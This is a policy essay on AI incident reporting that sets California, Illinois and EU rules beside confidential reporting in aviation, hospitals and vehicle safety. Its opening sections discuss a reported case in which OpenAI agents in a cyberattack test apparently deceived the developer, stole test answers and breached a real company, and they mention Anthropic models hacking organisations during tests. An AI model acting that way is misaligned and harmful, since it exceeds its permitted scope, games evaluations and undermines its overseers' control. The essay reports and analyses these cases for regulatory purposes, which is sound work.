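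The law also excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing whether its agents could carry out cyberattacks in a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena say the test was apparently not designed to make the agents deceive OpenAI or attack a real company, so the exclusion arguably does not apply. That seems right, because "this behavior" most naturally refers to the deception.

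They consider the last condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet because the breach fell so far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. But the text favors OpenAI less than they suggest, because the condition is that the model's conduct demonstrates increased *risk*, so the small amount of actual harm doesn't settle the matter. Two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, an unsupervised cyberattack and evasion of the developer's control, describe this breach fairly well. OpenAI could reply that stealing test answers is weak evidence about the risk of a billion-dollar disaster, and the law gives no baseline for "materially increased". Given the later findings, the argument for a duty to report looks at least as strong as the argument against.

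A law that needs this much interpretation is a poor trigger for a first report. Arnold and Llerena point out that a developer may not be able to tell whether a model deceived it until someone investigates, even though reports are supposed to provide that kind of information. They would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, indicate advanced capabilities in dangerous fields, or expose safety failures. They would also give agencies the power to investigate and refine the rules.

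Outsiders would have learned very little from a mandatory report. It could have omitted how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had and how long OpenAI took to notice, all of which Arnold and Llerena list as open questions. Even its short statement would have been exempt from disclosure.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has two main reporting duties. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, if those models pose "systemic risk". TechStory gives the threshold as 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These providers must report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures" to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and where appropriate to national authorities, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The AI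 Office has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

Article 55 does not set a deadline in days, but the general-purpose AI code of practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show compliance, allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Reports under the code are also meant to include much more than the state laws require, such as the chain of events and a root-cause analysis. In November 2025 the Commission published a reporting template that follows the code, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Commission does not consider a report an admission of wrongdoing, act legal notes.

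Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Latham & Watkins explain that providers must notify national market surveillance authorities of serious incidents. The deadline is usually 15 days, but it is shorter for deaths and infrastructure failures. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* lists death, serious damage to health, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment among the harms that count. In September 2025, the European Commission issued draft guidance and a reporting template (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but TechStory reports that a provisional deal in May moved several high-risk deadlines to late 2027 and 2028. The article may therefore produce few reports before then.

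Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets, source code, security interests and investigations. They must also delete data they no longer need, which could leave a later researcher with nothing to request. Unlike the state laws, Article 78 does not exempt incident reports outright from access requests. Regulation 1049/2001 therefore probably still applies to reports that the Commission holds, though its exceptions for commercial interests and investigations could prevent the release of much of their content. Article 78 also preserves the authorities' ability to issue warnings. As Arnold and Llerena note, its fifth paragraph allows the Commission and member states to share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements.

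### Models that stay inside the laboratory

SB 53 covers a frontier model whether or not the developer has released it, but the AI Act may not cover unreleased models. Under Article 2(8), quoted by Apollo Research, the Act does not apply to "research, testing or development activity" before a model reaches the market or enters service. The definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exception for research, development and prototyping, according to a European Commission consultation paper (2025). The Next Web reports that OpenAI says the main driver of the breach was an internal research model it never placed on the market. If so, the company can argue that Article 55 did not require a report about that model.

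The EU AI Act might still apply, for three reasons. First, Freshfields explains that under the Commission's guidelines, some internal use counts as placing a model on the market, including use in processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights. A model that helps to run a public chatbot might qualify, but one that is only being tested probably doesn't. Second, a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part in the breach, and if it was on the EU market, Article 55 could apply to its role. Third, Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions". The agents did attack a real company, but OpenAI had not planned a real-world test, which weakens this argument.

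The Commission's inquiries may settle some of this. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models hacked three organisations during tests, both told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 1 September the Commission said it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, a step that The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) calls preliminary. By mid-October the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacking incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says the Office had judged their voluntary disclosures insufficient.

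*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. On 6 December the Commission still said it was assessing the two companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but legal experts have questioned that interpretation. Fines could reach 3% of yearly sales. The AI Office can also demand further information, evaluate a model directly and request access to its source code (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). It could therefore obtain far more evidence than the companies have published, but Article 78 would limit how much it could share.

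### Why keep the reports secret?

California's legislature said in SB 53 that it was keeping these reports confidential because publishing them could endanger people or hamper the response to an incident. This reason is convincing for the first days or weeks, when a report may describe an unrepaired flaw or blame the wrong cause. Confidentiality may also make companies more willing to write down what they know. Arnold and Llerena want much broader reporting duties, but they still think companies need assurance that their intellectual property will stay private. They add that under a mostly voluntary system, companies that offer information face more scrutiny than those that don't.

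These reasons weaken once the developer has fixed the flaw, but the state exemptions still apply. The exemptions also apply regardless of what a report contains, so an unopened alert gets the same protection as the wording of an attack. Even under FOIA's Exemption 4, at least as the court read it in *Seife*, an agency must foresee some competitive harm before it withholds a business record.

A secret report can still prevent a similar incident if the agency understands it and warns the right people. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says that California's authorities need specialised expertise to evaluate incidents. Where the state laws cover passing on reports, they name only government recipients and create no explicit channel for warning another developer whose system has the same weakness. Arnold and Llerena say that assessments of internal models are "considerably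 less useful if locked away in a state agency in Illinois". They want governments to be able to inform the public and vulnerable companies where appropriate, and they credit outside experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, with asking many of the useful questions about the breach. Those experts could ask them only because OpenAI and Hugging Face had published information about it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants companies to be required to publish records of what engineers asked and what the agents did, according to The Next Web.

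The annual reports are too slow to fill this gap. If an Illinois developer reports an incident in January 2027, the state's first summary may not appear until January 2029. It would omit the company's name and might also omit the technical detail that another developer would need.

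## What aviation's record shows about confidential reporting

One argument for keeping AI incident reports secret is that companies will report more if they don't fear publicity. Aviation has decades of experience with this trade-off. Pilots and air traffic controllers see many of the industry's near misses, and sometimes cause them, so they care who will read a report. In Denmark, reports fell by half after the aviation authority had to release their contents, and rose sharply once a new law made them confidential. But the law changed two other things at the same time, so confidentiality may not explain the whole rise. Reports also prevent accidents only if somebody acts on them. US officials had years of reports about helicopters near Washington's Reagan National Airport before a collision there killed 67 people in January 2025.

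### Denmark before and after the 2001 law

In the 1990s, journalists could request Danish pilots' reports of safety problems, and prosecutors could charge a pilot whose report revealed a breach of the rules, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency.

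In 1997 the Danish aviation authority had to reveal the contents of reports under the country's freedom-of-information law. Christensen (2007), one of the authority's directors, said in the presentation *Learning from Incidents* that operators criticized the authority and the country's accident investigators stopped sending it supplementary information. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 level.

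The authority and the transport ministry began to discuss a new system that year. In 2000 the chairman of the controllers' association described the obstacles to reporting on prime-time television, and a parliamentary committee asked the association to explain its case, as GAIN's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) recounts. (GAIN was an international network of airlines, unions and regulators.) Parliament unanimously changed the law in 2001. The new system had three main features:

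- **Mandatory.** Pilots, controllers, certified mechanics and certified airports must report specified events. Anyone who fails to report can face a fine.
- **Confidential.** The reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and an official who discloses one commits an offence.
- **Non-punitive.** Nobody may prosecute or discipline a person for an event that the person reports within 72 hours. This immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse.

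*Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), an article in the online aviation safety encyclopedia SKYbrary, describes how confidential reporting works at Naviair, which employs Denmark's air traffic controllers. A supervisor puts each report in a locked compartment that only the safety investigators can open. The investigators may tell management who wrote a report only in cases of poor proficiency, gross negligence or substance abuse. Naviair can still retrain a controller or remove one from duty, as long as the purpose is safety and not punishment.

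The new system started on 15 August 2001, and Naviair's controllers filed 20 reports in the first 24 hours. The Danish figures cover different groups and periods:

| Reports counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| All reports to the authority | 1998, after the forced release | Half the 1996 number |
| Controllers' reports at Naviair | Year before the new system | 15 |
| Controllers' reports at Naviair | First year of the new system | 980 |
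| Controllers' reports of aircraft too close together | Year before, then first year | 15, then 40–50 |
| All reports to the authority | 2002 | 3,617 |
| All reports to the authority | Average year, August 2001 to March 2007 | About 3,700 |

The jump from 15 to 980 reports is misleading because controllers now had to report many events that they could previously ignore. EUROCONTROL's *Report on ATM Incident Reporting Culture* (2005), by the organisation that coordinates European air traffic management, recommends comparing only "losses of separation", when aircraft come too close together. Controllers had to report these under both systems. GAIN's figures show that such reports roughly tripled. The number of actual losses of separation in Denmark probably didn't triple within a year, so better reporting likely explains most of the increase.

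Pilots' reports rose by more than 75% over the first two years. Part of this may be a recovery from the forced release. If pilots' reports had halved by 1998 and stayed at that level until 2001, a 75% rise would have brought them back to only about 88% of the 1996 number. The increase also lasted. Christensen counts 20,722 reports of all kinds by 27 March 2007, an average of about 3,700 a year, which is slightly above the 2002 total.

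Sweden is a rough comparison. Its occurrence reports rose by about 20%, from 2,027 in 2001 to 2,440 in 2002, according to Transportstyrelsen (2006), the Swedish transport agency. Some of Denmark's rise might therefore have happened without the new law, but the Danish increase was much larger.

### Secrecy, immunity and the duty to report

By September 2001, newspapers could no longer obtain Danish air traffic controllers' reports of incidents such as two aircraft getting too close, prosecutors could no longer use those reports, and controllers could be fined for not reporting. All three changes took effect together, so the number of reports cannot show which one mattered most. A better test would have given some controllers immunity while leaving their reports open to the public, but nobody ran one.

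Naviair also made reporting easier and more worthwhile. It wrote to every controller, held briefings, introduced electronic forms and set up a department with six investigators and recording specialists. Controllers received feedback on their reports and attended safety briefings twice a year, with replays of radar recordings where possible. These efforts could have increased reporting even without a new law.

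The 1997 release comes closer to showing the effect of publicity alone, because neither of Denmark's ICAO papers mentions a change in punishment or in the duty to report that year. But prosecutors and employers, as well as journalists, could read a published report. Pilots may have stopped reporting because they feared losing their licences, and might have accepted publication with immunity.

A Dutch case suggests that prosecution can have a similar effect. In 2000 the police prosecuted three controllers over a 1998 runway incursion (an aircraft or vehicle on a runway when it shouldn't be there) at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. The Dutch air traffic control agency said that controllers' reports then halved, according to a 2004 editorial in Flight International. A EUROCONTROL official said that no such fall had appeared across Europe. The editorial gives no yearly counts, and the agency had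 an interest in discouraging prosecutions of its staff. But the editorial mentions no change in public access to reports, so fear of punishment alone may have caused the fall.

EUROCONTROL also found obstacles to reporting other than publicity. Its task force named fear of prosecution and a lack of confidentiality as the two main legal obstacles, but considered freedom-of-information law a major obstacle in only a minority of states. In a sample of twelve states and one international control centre, the most important obstacle was a poor safety culture, in which staff feared blame or saw no result from their reports. SKYbrary's *Voluntary Occurrence Reporting* expresses more concern about access laws, warning that they make confidentiality harder to guarantee and could limit reporting to the legal minimum.

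Confidentiality can change what people report as well as how often they report. *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (Dekker and Laursen, 2007) describes a two-year study of an unnamed organisation with 1,400 employees. At first, staff reported incidents to their managers, who usually responded with a reprimand or extra training. Employees were willing to confess a simple error because this ended the inquiry quickly. "I didn't tell the truth about what took place," one employee said, adding that the manager had encouraged this.

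The organisation then let staff report confidentially to a safety team made up of fellow operators. Reports became more frequent and detailed, and began to describe the conflicting goals and pressures behind mistakes. In interviews, staff said their main reason for reporting more was the chance to "make a difference", ahead of the lack of punishment. People may prefer to give the nobler reason, and the new team also understood the work better than the managers had. Still, the finding suggests that people could stop reporting to an agency that promises secrecy but never responds.

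### Whether more reports made flying safer

Reports can rise because more is going wrong or because people are hiding less. EUROCONTROL warns that the safest companies may at first look the least safe because they encourage staff to report. *Reporting culture*, from Finland's transport agency Traficom, notes that most reports in a healthy system are about minor events. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of safety without separate evidence of how often the events occur.

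Denmark's best evidence of safety learning concerns runway incursions. Early reports under the new system described many situations that could have led to one, and in autumn 2002 the authority began a broad campaign aimed at airlines, managers, flying schools and clubs. It found that the problem mainly affected leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. Christensen lists 23 incursions in private aviation in 2002, 52 in 2003, 31 in 2004, 18 in 2005 and 9 in 2006.

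A reporting system is supposed to produce this sequence, and the fall of more than 80% from the 2003 peak is encouraging. The campaign may have caused the peak by reminding pilots to report. The later fall is harder to interpret, because pilots may have flown less or lost interest in reporting. The steady overall volume of reports is some evidence against a loss of interest.

Stronger proof would be hard to obtain in any very safe industry because accidents are so rare. A country the size of Denmark could improve its safety considerably without a visible change in its accident rate. Dekker and Laursen cite a review of 58 studies of safety programmes in several industries, which found it almost impossible to separate the programmes' effects on organisational learning from other influences.

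According to GAIN, Danish law required the aviation authority, Statens Luftfartsvæsen, to publish statistics from de-identified reports twice a year, although the authority's own schedule was normally one anonymised report a year. These reports were mostly statistical until 2003. From 2004 they also included analysis and described the authority's response, so readers could check whether it was acting on the information. California's AI law, by comparison, requires only anonymised and aggregated information about incidents.

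### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

The United States created its confidential reporting system after a TWA airliner hit a hill near Washington in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same hill after misunderstanding the same approach instructions. United warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to pass the warning to TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and runs air traffic control, started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had reason to distrust an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over handling the reports in 1976.

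A report goes through five stages:

1. **Filing.** A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member describes the event on paper or online. The reporter's name and contact details go on a separate identification strip.
2. **Screening.** Aviation experts read the report. If it describes an accident or a crime, NASA passes it to the relevant authorities with the identity attached. If it describes an urgent hazard, NASA can send an alert to the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer without naming the reporter.
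3. **Follow-up.** An analyst may phone the reporter to clarify what happened and why.
4. **Removal of identities.** NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy. Analysts remove names and make dates, times and other revealing details less precise.
5. **Publication.** NASA adds selected reports to a public database, often with the reporter's own account of the event. A monthly bulletin, *CALLBACK*, retells some of them for pilots and other aviation workers.

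The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents and crimes. If it learns of a violation in another way, the returned strip can still protect the reporter from a fine or licence suspension, although the FAA can put the violation on the person's record. To qualify, the person must have filed within 10 days, and the violation must have been inadvertent. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, and it is not available to anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

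A report to NASA is at first confidential rather than anonymous, because analysts know who wrote it and can ask the reporter questions. Once NASA returns the strip that identifies the reporter, the report becomes practically anonymous. A court cannot make NASA reveal a name it no longer has. But if a pattern emerges two years later, nobody can call the reporter for missing details.

Dekker and Laursen attribute much of the success of NASA's reporting system to its independence from both the regulator and employers. They say it received an average of 30,000 reports a year in the early 2000s. But NASA cannot order an airline to change anything, and they note that limited resources often mean it can only send individual stories back to people who might face the same situation. The number of reports on a subject also does not show how common it is, because NASA does not verify most accounts and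 pilots have an extra incentive to report when they think they have broken a rule.

The database does show that an organisation can publish detailed accounts of individual mistakes without exposing the people who made them. But aviation reports are usually short, and their writers know that others will read them, whereas a user who confides in a chatbot doesn't expect the conversation to become incident evidence.

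### Accident investigation and cockpit recordings

Accident investigators work far more publicly, partly because the public usually learns of a crash within hours. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, publishes a preliminary report, then a docket of factual evidence, then its conclusions and recommendations. It gathered 19,000 pages of evidence on the Reagan National collision, according to FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame for last year’s DCA*. It also held a three-day public hearing.

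US law forbids the NTSB to release audio from cockpit recordings. The board must, however, release the parts of the written transcript that it considers relevant, either at a public hearing or when it publishes most of the other factual reports. In a lawsuit, a party can obtain more only if a judge reviews the material privately and decides that a fair trial requires it. These rules protect the crew and their families and make it easier for pilots to accept a microphone that records everything they say at work.

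Engineers elsewhere can still learn a great deal from the published words without hearing the crew's voices. Homendy's *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* gives the board's full analysis, including some of the helicopter crew's last words. The recording showed that the controller told the crew to pass behind the airliner, but a crew member blocked most of the instruction by pressing a microphone button for 0.8 seconds. The NTSB then recommended technology to warn of blocked transmissions.

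An independent board, not the airline or the army, listens to the whole recording and decides which words the public needs. A similar rule for chains of thought would let an outside investigator choose which passages to publish. US law also allows the NTSB to disclose a company's trade secrets when necessary to protect health and safety, normally after giving the company a chance to comment. FOIA's trade secret exemption has no such public-benefit test.

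ICAO's Annex 13, which sets the international standards for accident investigation, requires states to protect cockpit audio, witness statements, medical details and similar records. A state may release them for another purpose, such as a criminal trial, only if a designated authority decides that the benefits outweigh the likely damage to current and future investigations. Investigators may include protected material in the final report only where it is relevant to their analysis. The state should publish that report within 12 months if possible.

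### Rules for reports of lesser events

EU Regulation 376/2014 covers near misses and other safety problems as well as accidents. SKYbrary's *National Reporting Systems* notes that the regulation, like Annex 13, makes prevention the "sole objective" of reporting. Staff in specified jobs must report serious risks within 72 hours, and their organisation has another 72 hours to inform the authority. The organisation must also analyse the event. If it finds a safety risk, it must normally send its final results within three months. National authorities keep names out of their databases and publish a safety review at least once a year.

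The regulation also allows vetted access. The EU combines national reports in a central database, which is closed to the general public. Airlines, manufacturers, researchers and certain others can apply for information, and an official decides whether the request is justified. Successful applicants may use the information only for the purpose they stated. Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's general law on public access to documents, does not override these stricter rules.

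Under the EU regulation, employers generally may not punish staff over a report, except for wilful misconduct or a very serious disregard of an obvious risk. Protection against prosecution is weaker because national criminal law takes priority. EUROCONTROL criticised a similar clause in the regulation's 2003 predecessor as counterproductive. Denmark now handles its reports under the EU regulation, according to the Danish Civil Aviation and Railway Authority's *Reporting of occurrence*. In a student thesis based on interviews with 13 European airline captains, Bjørn and Grønlykke (2025) found that most liked the idea of fair treatment for honest mistakes, but that its potential to improve reporting remained unrealised.

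In the United States, the FAA can withhold safety information that people or companies provide voluntarily. It must first find that disclosure would discourage them from providing it, and that receiving such information helps the agency improve safety. The state AI laws require no such finding, because they give mandatory incident reports a blanket exemption from disclosure.

### The collision near Reagan National Airport

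On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter collided with American Airlines flight 5342 as the airliner was about to land. The helicopter was following a published route that crossed the approach to a runway. Even a helicopter that kept to the route's 200-foot altitude limit could pass only about 75 feet below a landing airliner if it flew near the riverbank. The army crew were flying above the limit.

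Homendy's account of the evidence shows that pilots, controllers and automatic systems had all recorded warning signs:

| Record from the Reagan National area | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' confidential reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 |
| Controllers' confidential safety reports on all subjects | January 2011 to August 2023 | 520 |
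| Radar records of airplanes and route helicopters within 500 feet of each other | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 |
| Events that FAA software flagged for review | June 2022 to May 2025 | 874 |

FAA reviewers classified none of the 874 flagged events as a near midair collision. They mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule and did not normally search the voluntary reports for accounts of the same event. Before the accident, the FAA had not used the radar records to track how often helicopters came close to airliners. Local controllers had understood the danger. After a near collision in the same area in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or removing the helicopter route, and later asked for warnings on pilots' charts. The FAA rejected the warnings, saying that "hotspots" referred to hazards on the ground.

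Many of the people at risk never saw all the evidence of the danger. The airline that operated the flight could not obtain the best data on close encounters. The army did not take part in the main programme for sharing aviation safety data. Helicopter pilots often didn't know they had set off collision alarms in other aircraft, because the FAA had no established process for telling them. When one helicopter operator found out, it changed its procedures.

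The probable cause in NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* includes the FAA's failure to review the available data and act on recommendations. The report lists the lack of effective data sharing as a contributing factor. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) also faults the Army, which did not monitor its helicopters' flight data and so missed how often they exceeded the altitude limit.

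Fear made matters worse. Homendy, the NTSB's chair, told the Senate that many people had been afraid to talk to investigators, and that retaliation occurred even after everyone had promised to avoid it. One FAA safety specialist would speak only after her retirement was final, and said that some events had gone unreported even though reporting them was required. The problem may be old, since in July 2007 the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine *AeroSafety World* quoted a controllers' union official who accused the FAA's air traffic organisation of having "a blame and punishment culture".

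Yet controllers at Reagan National told the NTSB that they felt comfortable using their confidential reporting programme, and the 520 reports support that account. Confidentiality seems to have worked for collecting concerns, even in an organisation where some people were afraid to speak openly, but it did not make managers act on those concerns.

The collision shows the danger of relying on a single agency to interpret evidence that others cannot check. It doesn't show that secrecy caused the accident or that publication would have prevented it. The FAA already had the evidence and the power to move the route. Outsiders with access to the same data might have noticed the pattern and pressured the agency, but the army did not routinely use even the safety information that the FAA had made public.

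The NTSB has asked the FAA to create a public database of close encounters and their locations, and to notify the people involved while the data is still available. The database could draw on radar, which records an encounter whether or not a controller reports it, so publishing those records would not deter reporting as publishing a controller's own report might. An AI system's logs can also record an incident that nobody reports, but the developer usually controls them. It is also uncertain whether companies respond to publicity and punishment as pilots do.

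## What health care and automated vehicles show about protected reports and public databases

Many aviation reports describe events that hurt nobody, so few people go to court to get them. Hospital reports often involve an injured patient whose family wants to know what the staff said, and promising the staff secrecy can keep that information from the family. The United States and England have written such promises into law. The US government also runs searchable public databases of medical-device failures and automated-vehicle crashes.

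There is no strong evidence that either protected reports or public databases reduced harm. Most American hospitals that use the protected reporting system value it, but very little of what they report reaches the national database. Outsiders have learned a lot from the public databases, even though regulators and companies withheld some of the most useful material.

### Privileged reports in American hospitals

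The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals voluntarily report errors to a patient safety organisation (PSO), which analyses the reports and advises its members. According to the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG, *Patient Safety Organizations*, 2019), material that a hospital prepares for and sends to a PSO becomes "patient safety work product". With limited exceptions, nobody can obtain this material through a lawsuit, a disciplinary case or a FOIA request.

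The privilege does not cover original records, such as the patient's medical record, billing and discharge information. Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the prescribed dose. The patient's lawyer can obtain the chart that shows the dose, but usually not the analysis that the hospital wrote for its PSO. A similar rule for the clinic leak would let the 212 patients seek the assistant's transcript in court, but would protect the developer's analysis of its mistakes. That seems a reasonable trade-off, because the patients could still get the facts and the developer would have less reason to avoid writing a frank account.

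The boundary has been hard to draw. An Illinois appeals court protected a pharmacy's incident reports in 2012, but the supreme courts of Kentucky (2014) and Florida (2017) refused to protect reports that state law required. A hospital that must report an event to its state therefore can't be sure which of its documents are privileged. AI developers could face the same uncertainty if a voluntary, privileged system operated alongside the mandatory state reports.

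The HHS inspector general surveyed a random sample of 598 general hospitals in 2018, and 474 answered. Of these, 59% worked with a PSO. Among the participants, 97% found the relationship valuable and 80% said that feedback had helped prevent later events. One hospital described an alert from its PSO about a malfunctioning device. The inspector general did not verify the hospitals' opinions. Legal protection was a very important reason for joining for 83% of participants, and 94% cited the chance to improve safety. Staff in Dekker and Laursen's aviation study also ranked improving safety above legal protection among their reasons.

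The Act also created a national database to combine reports from PSOs. According to HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), only three PSOs sent it data in 2022. They submitted 200,110 reports, while one PSO said that it alone collects 500,000 a year. Many PSOs use incompatible formats, and experts told the inspectors that the database's published analyses were too general to be worth the effort. A contractor removes identities before the health department receives any reports, but some hospitals still feared that the department would use the reports to punish them.

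Inspectors found that 27% of hospitalised Medicare patients (mostly people over 65) suffered harm in 2008, when PSOs began operating, and 25% in 2018. Two years of data without a comparison group can't show how much the programme affected this rate, which might have risen without it. Still, such a small drop makes it hard to believe that the programme was a large national success. HHS OIG concludes that it helped some hospitals and regions but fell short nationally.

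Hospitals' own systems missed 49% of the harm events that inspectors identified, and a legal privilege for reports can't help hospitals share events they never noticed. HHS OIG's memorandum *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* also raised concerns that hospitals were not consistently following mandatory reporting rules, even for events they had recorded.

Patient advocates told the inspectors that some hospitals may report an event to a PSO solely to hide it from the family. The inspector general did not establish how often this happens. Most of the five PSOs the inspectors interviewed also refused reports from patients, and PSOs may hesitate partly because they don't know whether the privilege covers such reports. They probably miss information as a result. Wei and Heim cite a study of an emergency department in which staff reports identified most new incidents,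 but reports from patients and families also helped.

### England's safe space

England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) is a public investigator that took its present legal form in October 2023. Under the *Health and Care Act 2022*, its investigators can enter premises, seize documents and require people to answer questions, although people can refuse to give answers that might incriminate them. In return, HSSIB must keep secret all information, documents and equipment it holds for investigating a safety incident, unless the material is already lawfully public. This protection is called "safe space", and an employee who knowingly discloses protected material without permission commits an offence.

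HSSIB must publish a final report on every investigation it completes, with its findings of fact, analysis and recommendations. The report cannot assign blame, and it cannot name staff or witnesses without their consent. It can include protected material if the benefit to patients outweighs the risk of deterring future witnesses. Anyone who receives a recommendation must reply in writing by a deadline, saying what they propose to do, and HSSIB may publish the reply. They don't have to carry out the recommendation, but the duty to reply stops them from quietly ignoring it, as the FAA could with its controllers' warnings about helicopters.

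Two of the exceptions to secrecy are especially relevant to AI incidents. One lets HSSIB give protected material to someone who can deal with a "serious and continuing risk" to patients or the public, but only as much as that person needs. An equivalent rule for AI would let a regulator send the exact wording of an attack to another developer whose system has the same weakness. The American state AI laws do not explicitly provide for this.

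The High Court can also order disclosure, but only if it decides that the interests of justice outweigh any harm to investigations, including the risk that people will stop providing information, and any harm to the improvement of care. A party needs a similar order to use a published HSSIB report as evidence in court. The government originally planned to give coroners access to the protected material, according to MDU Journal's *Safe spaces and the Health Services Safety Investigations Body*. The MDU, which defends doctors, campaigned to strengthen the safe space, and the Act as passed contains no exception for coroners.

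Lawyers for patients object that the law shuts out the people with the most at stake. Hodge Jones & Allen's *The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB)* describes a client who had an arguable right to see investigators' documents until the Act removed it. HSSIB must publish how it will involve families in investigations as far as is reasonable, and hospitals still owe patients a duty of candour. Families can also ask the hospital for the patient's notes, but none of these measures gives them access to the staff's interviews.

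A case from Sheffield shows why interviews can matter. A boy born in 2020 collapsed on his mother's breast about an hour after birth and now has severe cerebral palsy. His parents say they asked the midwives several times to check him. HSSIB's predecessor interviewed the mother and midwives a few weeks after the birth but refused to release the transcripts. *Landmark court order requires HSSIB to disclose confidential interviews*, from the family's solicitors, Fieldfisher, reports that the hospital first denied that the parents had raised concerns, and that the key midwife claimed to remember little. The hospital then filed a more detailed defence. The interviews were probably the earliest accounts available, and a judge ordered their release in 2023.

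The investigators had argued that clinicians would stop cooperating. The judge disagreed, partly because HSIB's rules had always allowed disclosure under a court order. Clyde & Co's *Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB) ordered to disclose transcripts of interviews* (2023) called the ruling worrying and predicted more applications for disclosure. The ruling does not apply to HSSIB, which has stronger protection under the Act, but it applies to maternity investigations, which are now run separately. Medical Protection's *What does 'safe space' mean for safety investigations in the NHS?* says there are about 1,000 maternity investigations a year. Their reports go to the hospital and family and are not published.

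England therefore has one investigation system with a statutory safe space and one without. Researchers could compare how willingly staff speak to investigators in each, though the investigations differ in other ways. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison or a measurement of HSSIB's effect on harm.

Many people in patient safety believe the protection matters. In 2026 the government proposed moving HSSIB's work into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects and regulates hospitals. Patient safety managers worried that staff would stop trusting the safe space even if the law kept it, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026). Ministers dropped the plan in October.

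The argument for a safe space applies only partly to AI evidence. A frightened midwife may say less, and so may an engineer who approved a risky test. An AI system's log of its actions does not become less accurate or complete because a court might read it. The argument therefore supports protecting staff interviews more strongly than protecting logs. However, a company that expects to disclose its logs may keep fewer of them.

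### The device reports missing from MAUDE

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a much more open approach to medical devices. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 days. The FDA removes trade secrets and patients' identities, then puts the reports in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Doctors, journalists and rival manufacturers can read individual accounts of what went wrong.

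For about two decades, however, MAUDE was missing millions of events. From the late 1990s the FDA let some manufacturers report well-known problems in periodic summaries instead of individual reports. This saved work for the manufacturers and the FDA, and the FDA could still analyse the summaries, but they did not appear in MAUDE. In March 2019 Kaiser Health News revealed that companies had reported at least 1.1 million incidents through this programme since 2016.

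In 2016 MAUDE received 84 reports of surgical stapler injuries or malfunctions, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into the hidden file. A surgeon who searched MAUDE that year could reasonably have concluded that staplers rarely failed. A database labeled as incomplete would have done less harm, because the surgeon would have known to ask for the missing reports.

The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released about 5.7 million of the hidden reports. It also warned surgeons about staplers, citing more than 41,000 reports from 2011 to early 2018, including 366 about deaths. In 2021 it placed staplers for internal use in a stricter regulatory category, which requires performance testing and clearer labelling. This is one of the better examples of using incident reports to learn about safety, but the journalists don't deserve all the credit, because the FDA already had the data and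 was studying the problem when their story appeared.

Summary reporting may still make sense for frequent, well-understood AI failures, since nobody needs a full narrative of every invented citation. The FDA's mistake was to leave the summaries out of the public count. A regulator that withholds AI incident reports could at least publish how many it has withheld, by type of system.

### Crash reports without the story

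The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, has required reports of automated-driving crashes since 2021. The current version of its order, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. It covers automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which can steer and control speed but requires a human to stay attentive.

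A company must report a crash within five days of learning about it if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before impact and one of these things happened:

- Someone died or went to hospital.
- A vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car.
- An airbag deployed.
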